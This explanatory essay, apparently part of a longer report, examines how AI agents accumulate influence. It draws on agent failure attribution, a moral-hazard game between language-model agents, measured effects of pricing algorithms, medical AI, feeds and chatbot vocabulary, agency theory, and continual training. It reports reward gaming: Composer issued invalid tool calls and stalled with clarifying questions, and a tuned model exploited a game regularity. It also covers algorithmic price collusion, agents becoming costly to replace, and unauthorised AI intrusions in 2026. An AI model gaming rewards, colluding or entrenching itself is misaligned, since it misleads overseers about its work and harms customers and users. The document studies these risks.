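If the members of Holmstrom's team were fully logged AI agents, their owner could pay each one for its effort directly. But as with a single agent, the log would not show her how much each step contributed to the result.

Researchers face this difficulty when a group of language-model agents fails at a task. According to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), finding the responsible agent and step is often subtle work that takes a lot of human effort, even with the log. The paper therefore tests whether language models can do it. In one method the model reads the whole log at once, in another it reads the log step by step, and in the third it decides which half of the log contains the mistake.

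All such methods need a definition of the responsible step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. These definitions suit a wrong calculation or a deleted file but fit accumulated influence poorly. Suppose a firm loses its ability to switch suppliers once its purchasing agent has made ten picks that each increase its reliance on one supplier. Under the second definition, the tenth pick is the responsible step because the firm could still have avoided the outcome after the ninth, even though each of the first nine contributed just as much.

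### Language models in Holmstrom's team

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a text game to test whether language models respond to the incentives in Holmstrom's theory. In the basic version, two agents must each choose from several options, one of which is unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but the other agent can by making a query, which means giving up 0.10 and the chance to earn 0.35 on a question of its own. The agent that made the query can then post an anonymous warning. Half of the available team score depends on both agents making the right final choice.

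Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every game, compared with 77.8% of games for pairs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 22.2% for pairs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Anthropic's Fable 5 and eight of the 14 open-weight models never succeeded. Some models often gave answers in an invalid format, so low success is not always evidence of free riding.

A second experiment isolated the private incentive. Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the pair succeeded if the agent made a query and failed otherwise. Success was worth 1 to the two agents together. Making a query cost the agent a total of 0.35 + *k*, where *k* was the query cost. This total was always less than 1, so a query always benefited the pair, but it benefited the agent only if its share of the team reward was larger than 0.35 + *k*. Malenfant varied the share across nine query costs and recorded 3,015 decisions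 per model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Sol never made a query when its share was just below the threshold and always made one when it was just above. Nemotron made 0 queries in 405 decisions just below the threshold and 404 in 405 just above it.

Other results fit the theory less well. Fable 5 made the query in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. Opus made the query in 46.3% of such cases but in only 14.8% of those just below the threshold, so it must have queried more often where its own loss was larger. Both models sometimes acknowledged the loss in their written reasoning but gave priority to protecting the other agent.

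Private incentives also mattered less when the models played the full game with each other. At query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair does best if both agents query, but each gains by leaving it to the other. At a cost of 0.30, Sol still queried 70% of the time and Opus 46%. At 0.40, where queries no longer benefit the pair, these rates fell to 4% and 13%. Malenfant ran only 45 games per setting. Because each game had two players, the results don't show how incentives change when credit is divided among many agents.

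The experiments also show that a good result reveals little about its cause. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to raise its score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, a regularity Malenfant had built into the game. Removing the regularity cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero. Opus reached 100% with three different sets of instructions. It made a query every time with one set and almost never with the other two.

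Malenfant developed a method called CREDIT to reward only queries that helped. It replays the same game with and without a query, for every relevant possibility about which option is unsafe, and gives credit only if the query improves the result each time. In tests on five models, the instructions it produced still relied on queries after the regularity changed, though the open-weight models often failed to use the warnings. This kind of attribution is possible because a game can restart from the same position with one action changed, but the purchasing firm can't rerun last year with a different supplier.

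## Measured cases of slow effects on markets, people and institutions

Researchers have measured some slow effects of algorithms and AI systems, even though nobody can replay a real market. They did this by comparing places that the systems reached at different times, or by choosing at random who used them. The evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### Petrol prices in Germany

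Germany's price-disclosure policy for petrol gives researchers frequent price records for every station in the country, but the records do not show which stations let software choose their prices. Such software became widely available in 2017. In the working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used the prices to infer which stations had adopted it and when. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these shifted within eight weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

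A station that adopts the software may also have a better manager, so Assad and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with a station's profits. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, because a brand's head office can subsidise or support the switch. The method would fail if the head offices that promoted the software made other changes at their stations at the same time.

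Adopting the software raised the average margin over the wholesale price by about 9%, but margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same when only one adopted the software and rose by 2.2 cents a litre, or about 28%, when both did. If better forecasts of demand had caused the increase, stations without competitors should have gained too, so Assad and colleagues concluded that the software had weakened competition. The 2.2-cent increase adds about €1.10 before tax to the price of filling a 50-litre tank, which is easy to miss among ordinary price changes.

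Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, so a review after six months would have found no increase. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the algorithms had gradually learned not to undercut each other, as learning algorithms do in simulations.

The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the 2020 paper, summarised a revised analysis in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. With four signs of adoption and a four-week window, only about 20% of stations counted as adopters. Margins now rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations, all of which had adopted. In the 2020 paper, using local broadband quality as an alternative instrument had given estimates about five times as large as the main ones. The version that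 Assad, Clark and colleagues published in 2024 again found that margins in small markets rose only if every station adopted. The one-year delay comes from the 2020 version.

Clark and Ershov also report that once every station in a market had the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, while its response to price increases did not change. A rival that expects an immediate response has little to gain from cutting its price, so prices can stay high even though each cut looks like ordinary competition.

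Even good evidence of this effect might not support a penalty. Clark and Ershov explain that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, because the law focuses on communication between competitors. They suggest that authorities could instead test an algorithm in simulated markets before firms use it, since its pricing rules are in its code.

In many simulations, simple algorithms that learn only from their own past profits end up charging more than the competitive price, according to the literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues extended these experiments to agents built on language models. They tested whether such agents reach high prices without being told to collude, and how.

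Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than simulated ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows in a model that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent has more reason to undercut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also points out that most of the research concerns markets with two sellers. Both theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion gets harder with more sellers.

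### Doctors' unaided detection rates

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. One standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether this rate falls when doctors who have become used to AI work without it.

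Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Because of a separate trial, the software was active only on randomly chosen days, so the doctors also kept working without it. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

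The unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the result held after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The random schedule does not help to confirm the fall, because it began only when the software arrived. It allows a comparison of assisted and unassisted examinations by doctors who had all been exposed to the software. The rate was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, which makes the software look useful, but the doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if exposure to it has made the doctors in the comparison group worse.

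The firm with the purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it randomly assigned some orders to the agent and others to its own staff to compare them. If the staff have lost touch with suppliers because the agent has handled most of the buying, the agent will do better in the test, partly because of the reliance it helped create.

The before-and-after comparison has several weaknesses. Examinations at the centres, counting those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. The mix of patients also changed, although the larger share of men in the second period should have raised the detection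 rate.

The result also depends heavily on a few people. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors but by only 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, and the latter fall is not statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. A comparison of this size can reliably detect only a fall of at least about 6.5 points, so it might well have missed a smaller one. A statistically significant estimate from such a study is also likely to be too high.

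In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested a more favourable reading, that doctors may practise spotting growths less because the software does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They recommended that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study.

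A larger study in Norway has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian rate is the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which differs slightly from what the Polish rate measures.

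| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI on some days, while still using it on others | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a permanent loss of that size looks unlikely, though a temporary one remains possible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that its effect on them may have been stronger and may fade once the software is gone. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer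 examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline. Over that time, doctors may improve for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Political opinions and X's feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and were less active on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that this does not rule out political influence, because an algorithm may change people's views when they first start using it, and those changes may remain after they stop.

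To test this, the researchers ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. Before the experiment, 24% of the participants used a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed. The others used X's default feed, in which an algorithm chose and ordered the posts. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups to either feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

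The first group was 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed gave more conservative answers about policy and current events than those who didn't, by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who moved considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The algorithm had no significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility towards the other party.

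Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes. This result comes from 3,759 people, about three times as many as the first result, so a small sample does not explain it.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative content and gave less prominence to traditional news media. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. People tended to keep following the activists they had found through the algorithm after it was turned off, so those activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

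The list of accounts a user follows is a simple kind of accumulated influence. It remains after the algorithm that helped build it is switched off, much as the special ordering channels remain after the firm replaces its purchasing agent. An auditor who tested X's algorithm only by switching it off would probably have concluded that it had no political influence.

The comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is limited because people had not been assigned to their original feeds at random. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may be easier to influence with an algorithm than those who had kept the default. Differences between X and Meta's platforms may explain some of the contrast with the 2020 studies, but neither experiment found an effect on polarisation.

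### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous", unusually often. If these words become more common in writing, people may simply be pasting in the chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since updated). They collected podcasts and trained a classifier to pick out unscripted conversation, which left 824,634 episodes.

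Almost everyone could use ChatGPT from its release in November 2022, so there was no obvious control group of speakers. Yakura and colleagues compared words instead. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of other words whose use had followed the same course before the release. They used it to estimate how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had not appeared. They avoided choosing control words for similar meaning, because ChatGPT might have affected those too.

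Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the synthetic control predicted (confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result was not significant at the 5% level. It was 9% in a general sample, and use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts.

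Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the predicted level, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in the general sample. By that time many people recognised it as a chatbot word, and OpenAI had made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than before.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in speech after its release. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier months as false release dates, and the average trend for these words was flat.

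They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". When people then described the pictures aloud, they used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% if it had used the other one. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. This confirms that people pick up words from a chatbot, though three minutes is much shorter than the months covered by the podcast data. Some of the change in podcasts may also have spread from one speaker to another.

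Researchers could trace this effect to its source because a single model dominated the market for about 18 months and had distinctive habits, such as using "delve", that were almost enough to identify it. They would have far less evidence if a chatbot slightly changed which arguments people found convincing, or if many models had the same effect.

### Institutions

None of these studies measured a change in how an institution makes decisions. The nearest evidence is research, cited by Yakura and colleagues, in which "delve" became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews soon after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that some reviewers used a chatbot for their reports, but it does not show whether journals accepted different papers as a result. To find out, researchers would need data comparable to those from the German petrol market, covering many journals whose reviewers took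 up chatbots at different times, with a record of every decision. They would also need a way to judge whether decisions had improved or worsened, and peer review has no measure as simple as a detection rate.

### Unauthorised intrusions in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation. The companies sometimes discovered this late, but investigators could then reconstruct what the agents had done from records. An intrusion consists of particular steps on particular machines, so the evidence usually exists before anyone looks for it. In contrast, researchers eventually found effects that no single petrol price or podcast would have revealed, and in Germany the effect did not exist for the first year.

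### Whether the systems were rewarded for these effects

None of the evidence shows that a system produced a slow effect because it was rewarded for it. Budzyń and colleagues describe no way the colonoscopy software could have benefited from a decline in the doctors' skills. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, but Yakura and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT was rewarded when people started saying "delve". X's algorithm increased engagement and changed opinions, but the experiment does not establish whether the change in opinions contributed to the engagement or, if it did, whether the algorithm would have learned from that.

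The petrol stations come closest. Assad and colleagues describe one product, Pricecast Fuel from the Danish company a2i Systems, which chooses prices to maximise a station's profit and then uses the resulting sales data to improve its choices. If a certain way of pricing led a rival to stop undercutting the station, profit would rise and the software could price that way more often. But they did not observe which software a station used or how it learned. The one-year delay is consistent with this kind of learning, but also with owners taking a year to trust the software and stop overriding its prices.

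The petrol case also differs from the purchasing example, where the firm itself bears the cost. The station owners got the higher profits they wanted, and drivers paid more.

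## How approved steps add up to influence

A user of X can look up the accounts she follows, including any that the algorithm led her to. The firm could list some forms of the purchasing agent's influence just as easily, but not those that depend on what would happen if the agent were gone.

### What accumulates

| What accumulates | In the purchasing example | What a log or inventory shows | What it misses |
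|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Passwords, spending limits | Each grant, and the current total if the firm keeps a list | Access that suppliers give the agent on their own systems |
| Reliance | Staff stop placing orders themselves | How many orders go through the agent | How well the firm would buy without it |
| Exclusive knowledge | Which supplier runs late in August, and why | The facts, scattered over thousands of entries | Which entries matter, and what the agent learned in training |
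| Relationships | Suppliers who give the agent's orders priority | Every message | Whether a supplier would treat anyone else as well |
| Control of defaults and formats | The order form, the shortlist of suppliers | Which forms and lists are in use | What people would choose without them, and the cost of changing them |

Permissions are the easiest to check, because the firm grants most of them. A complete list might show that the agent can spend ten times as much as it could a year ago, even if nobody objected to any single increase. Reliance is much harder to check. If the agent places 95% of orders, the staff might be able to take over tomorrow, or they might have forgotten how. The Polish study of colonoscopies could look for a loss of skill only because the doctors still worked without the software on some days.

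Knowledge can be exclusive even when every document is available. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) describe a secretary who organises files in a way that nobody else can easily figure out. The employer could have a complete inventory of the files and still need the secretary. They also mention that the film-maker Steven Spielberg threatened to stop working with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. Spielberg's loyalty to Ross was worth a great deal to the company.

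An agent's control of defaults is visible in the log but easy to underrate. If the agent draws up a shortlist of three suppliers and a manager picks one, the log correctly records that a human decided. The log also contains the search that produced the shortlist, but the manager has little reason to read that part when all three suppliers are good.

### Fifty picks, one at a time

Suppose the firm buys 50 products, and each week the agent chooses a supplier for one of them. It always picks one that takes orders only through the agent's channel. At the start, replacing the agent would take 10 working days, and each pick adds one more. The first pick raises the total from 10 days to 11, or 10%, and the 50th raises it from 59 to 60, or less than 2%. A reviewer who compares each week with the one before sees smaller and smaller percentage increases, even though the total has grown sixfold. If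 she was told to flag only picks that add more than five days, she would not flag any of them.

The earlier picks also change which later decisions make sense. Suppose an employee spends 10 hours a week maintaining the firm's own ordering process, no matter how many products go through it. In week 1, closing that process would mean moving all 50 products to the agent's channel at once, and management would probably want to discuss it. After 45 picks, closing it would mean moving only five products and would save the same 10 hours a week. It then looks like a minor cleanup, and may even be the right decision, but nobody has compared the firm's position now with its position in week 1.

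Undoing the picks one at a time is no easier. Once the firm has closed its own process, handling a single product itself again would take 10 hours a week, and the firm would still depend on the agent for the other 49.

Step-by-step review can work if the reviewer correctly values every change in the firm's position, because those values add up to the value of the whole change. She goes wrong by leaving out the same thing each time. Suppose each pick saves the firm $100 through smoother ordering but reduces its ability to switch, a loss of $150. If she counts only the savings, she will have recorded a gain of $5,000 after 50 picks, while the firm is $2,500 worse off. A $150 omission is too small to justify an inquiry into one order, but the omissions don't average out because each one overstates the firm's gain.

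### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

The economists Shleifer and Vishny modelled a close human precedent, a manager who spends shareholders' money on projects that he can run better than any likely replacement. The board can see these projects but lets them go ahead, either because it lacks the information to judge them or because it agrees with his general strategy. Even years later, it may be very hard to tell whether he paid 10% too much for a company with a long-lived, growing income.

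In the model, an investment of size I costs p per unit and brings in α · B(I). Here α is the manager's ability, and B(I) rises with the investment, but by less and less. The firm's value before the manager's pay is

V = α · B(I) − p · I

The current manager's ability with these assets, α_inc, is higher than that of the best replacement, α_alt. For simplicity, the model assumes that nobody can resell the assets, so a replacement would inherit all of them. The firm is therefore better off with the current manager by

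(α_inc − α_alt) · B(I)

The firm has already paid for the investment, so its cost no longer counts. The manager negotiates his pay at this point, and the larger the difference, the more he can demand. Shleifer and Vishny chose this order of events because boards often approve such investments before they fully understand the consequences.

The firm does best if the manager stops investing when one more unit brings in only as much as it costs, so that α_inc · B′(I) = p. But if he owns a fraction θ of the shares, he chooses the investment that satisfies

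θ · [α_inc · B′(I) − p] + (1 − θ) · f′ · (α_inc − α_alt) · B′(I) = 0

f′ is the part of any increase in the difference that he receives as pay. At the firm's best level of investment, the first term is zero and the second is still positive, so he keeps going. He stops only when the falling value of his own shares outweighs the extra pay.

For example, let B(I) be 2√I and p be 1, with abilities of 10 and 9. The manager owns 4% of the firm and receives a quarter of the difference as pay. The best investment for the firm is 100, which would make it worth 100 before his pay and earn him 5. He instead invests 256, which lowers the firm's value to 64 and raises his pay to 8. The firm loses 36 so that he can earn 3 more, which illustrates Shleifer and Vishny's point that managers can cause enormous waste in pursuit of fairly small gains.

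Firing him would still be a mistake, because with the investment in place the firm would be worth only 32 under the replacement, compared with 56 under him after his pay. Like the firm that closes its ordering process after 45 picks, the board makes the right decision in a situation it should have avoided.

The manager's protection depends on how hard his investments are to reverse. Hiring extra workers protects him little because a successor can dismiss them, but a specialised plant that the firm could sell only at a heavy loss protects him much more. The forms of influence in the purchasing example also differ in how hard they are to reverse. The firm can revoke a password in a minute, but staff may need months to relearn how to do the purchasing.

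Shareholders can lose even when the investment is the best available, because the manager can then claim a larger share of what it earns. So the purchasing firm needs to check more than whether the agent chose a good supplier.

Shleifer and Vishny use the same idea to explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing him would have hurt shareholders. If customers and suppliers trust him personally, he can take their business with him when the board fires him. When he dies, the firm probably keeps many of the contracts and no longer has to pay him.

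One remedy they discuss is to give each division a fixed investment budget, so that head office can see a manager's results before he invests more, though this also blocks some good projects. Another is to offer the manager generous severance pay, so that he has less reason to protect his job.

The paper is mainly theoretical. It cites studies in which firms lost value through acquisitions and oil exploration, particularly when managers owned few shares. But the same results would be expected if managers simply enjoyed running large businesses, and Shleifer and Vishny admit that this explanation would be extremely difficult to rule out.

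### Growth beyond the profitable size

A manager can also gain power from growth that has nothing to do with his particular skills. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers tend to expand their firms beyond the most profitable size because growth gives them more resources to control and usually comes with higher pay. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions also have a reason to grow, since they need a steady supply of new posts.

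This temptation is strongest in firms with a lot of free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project worth its cost. If managers pay it out to shareholders, they have less to control and may have to justify their next project to outside investors. Jensen recommended debt as a check, since lenders can take the firm to court if it fails to pay.

His main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and profits were high. Then consumption fell and exploration became more expensive, so the industry needed to shrink. The companies kept exploring, although what they found in 1982–84 was worth an estimated 90 cents or less for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

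Shareholders could see the oil industry's growth. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration, but the industry kept spending heavily for years. Jensen describes several companies that cut back after other firms took them over or threatened to, and one, Arco, that did so voluntarily.

### An agent that needs neither position nor pay

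Shleifer and Vishny deliberately left open whether managers want wealth, fame or perks, and assumed only that being hard to replace helps a manager get what he wants. Even that assumption isn't needed for the purchasing agent, which can come to be relied on without intending it. Through trial and error, it could arrive at the same kind of choice a manager makes when he works out which projects will protect him.

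The agent's behaviour is also limited differently from the manager's. In the numerical example, the manager stops at 256 because he owns 4% of the firm. The agent owns nothing, so only its reward can limit it, which in the example means the 0.1 it gives up with each pick. Severance pay would have no effect on an agent that has no preference for keeping its job.

A firm can copy an agent's instructions and records far more easily than it can copy what a manager knows. If several vendors sold agents that could all use the same ordering channels, the firm could switch between them and none would have much bargaining power. But if only one vendor's models work smoothly with those channels, the firm depends on that vendor. The vendor can then raise its price when the contract comes up for renewal, even if nobody there planned the dependence.

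### Does agency theory predict only modest losses?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which people gradually lose control of society, partly because systems that expand their own influence tend to become dominant. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that this scenario does not fit the large literature on principals and agents.

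Agency rents are the extra gains that agents keep because principals and rival agents cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson expects these rents, and the other losses from imperfect delegation, to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so if AI agents did twice as much for people, people would lose about twice as much but still be better off. Most models of delegation already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents and losses in them are typically modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones.

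Christiano replied in the comments that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that a principal who cannot follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks the agent's information, and he expected her losses to be similar. He also thought the young monarch could be worse off once a neighbouring king had much smarter advisers, because to keep up she would have to leave more and more decisions to advisers whose reasoning she could no longer follow. Hanson answered that models with less rational principals exist and do not show huge rents, and he asked for a concrete model that did.

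Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later searched for such models and consulted several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, which is very little evidence for either side. They also warned that results depend heavily on the details of each model. For instance, complex tasks tend to raise rents, while competition between agents that are easy to copy could lower them.

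Carlier and Davidson also thought rents were too narrow a measure of harm. If an agent spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, the rent includes only the earnings. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually high rents. People might even become richer in absolute terms, but their share of influence over the future would shrink as AI systems gradually accumulated ordinary rents. Carlier and Davidson concluded that agency theory is compatible with this scenario but of little use for understanding what AI systems would later do with their influence.

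The purchasing example supports their point about measurement. The agent keeps no money, so a search for rents would find nothing, even though the time needed to replace the agent has grown from 10 days to 60. Small rents can also come with large losses. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the manager's pay rises by 3 while the firm loses 36.

Hanson lists unique agents among the factors that make delegation harder. A model that treats an agent's uniqueness as fixed doesn't account for agents whose own choices make them harder to replace, such as Shleifer and Vishny's manager and the purchasing agent.

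But this doesn't mean the losses are unlimited. Shleifer and Vishny expect the board or a hostile buyer to step in eventually when profits fall too low. Having to spend 60 days replacing a purchasing agent is costly for a firm, but the firm can recover.

### Losing influence when no system seeks it

A whole society might find it much harder to regain lost influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through small advances in AI, without any AI system seeking power.

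According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without them. Workers earn the money they spend as consumers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI replaced most human labour, both kinds of influence would weaken, even if nobody had voted for that change. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

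Each step would have a sensible reason. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. People may stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over. Trying to repair the damage in one area can also increase dependence in another. For example, taxing AI companies and distributing the money would protect people's incomes but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

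Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions, and economic growth can hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-driven businesses outbid them for land and energy.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, one manager chooses the investments that tie the firm to him, but here nobody makes such a choice. Each AI system could do exactly what its user asked and still contribute to the drift, so a review of whether the systems followed their instructions would find no fault. The people who approved each step would have gained from it, while the loss of influence would be spread over everyone.

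A firm could become dependent on its purchasing agent even if AI never improved again. The argument about whole societies needs much stronger assumptions, and it rests on reasoning and historical comparisons because nobody has measured such a loss. It requires AI to become better and cheaper than people at nearly all cognitive work. Earlier technologies did not, and labour's share of the US economy held steady through a century of automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume, openly or not, that AI will advance without interruption.

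## How continual training on deployment outcomes can reward influence

The purchasing agent can become hard to replace without planning to, but only if its training favours the picks that build reliance. Each of those picks lowers the agent's reward at first. Training will therefore discourage them unless it also credits them with some of the later gains, which depends on how the firm trains the agent once it is in use.

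Many developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release until the next version. Others use continual training, repeatedly updating a deployed model on the results of its own use. They often do this with reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when high reward follows it and less likely when low reward does.

### Companies that train on live results

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current version, turns their responses into reward and adjusts the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the process. Each round takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions in a day.

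Cursor measured the benefit in A/B tests, which give some users the old version and others the new one. The model was Composer 1.5, which Cursor had announced in February (*Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026). The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

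Composer also learned two ways to avoid losing reward without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by issuing requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting. Cursor then counted invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor saw through its monitoring that the rate of edits had changed, and adjusted the reward.

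Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because tricks that pass a benchmark are less likely to satisfy real users. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The purchasing firm's reward doesn't meet this condition because it leaves out the firm's ability to switch suppliers. The firm's staff also have little reason to complain about cheap supplies that arrive on time.

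At the time of the post, Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so users will respond only every few hours and judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They are adapting the training to this slower feedback and exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Cursor describes a later model, Composer 2.5, as better at sustained work on long tasks.

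Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that continual training should be much more common. In their view, a system should never stop learning if it still receives a reliable reward and works in a world too complex to master in advance. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor updates it in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. After training on live feedback, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

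Behdin and colleagues would prefer the system itself to decide when and how to update, without waiting for engineers. They argue that it should keep training partly because its actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes, and a fixed model would fall behind. But the same training could reward the recommender for changing those tastes if the new ones are easier to satisfy.

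### Lyft's credit for later rides

The ride-hailing company Lyft deliberately gives credit for later effects. A driver who takes a passenger across town will look for the next one there, so a match affects the driver's later earnings as well as the current fare. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how Lyft's system estimates V(s), the amount that an available driver in situation *s* can expect to earn over the following hours. The situation consists mainly of a place and a time. After each match, the system updates its estimate:

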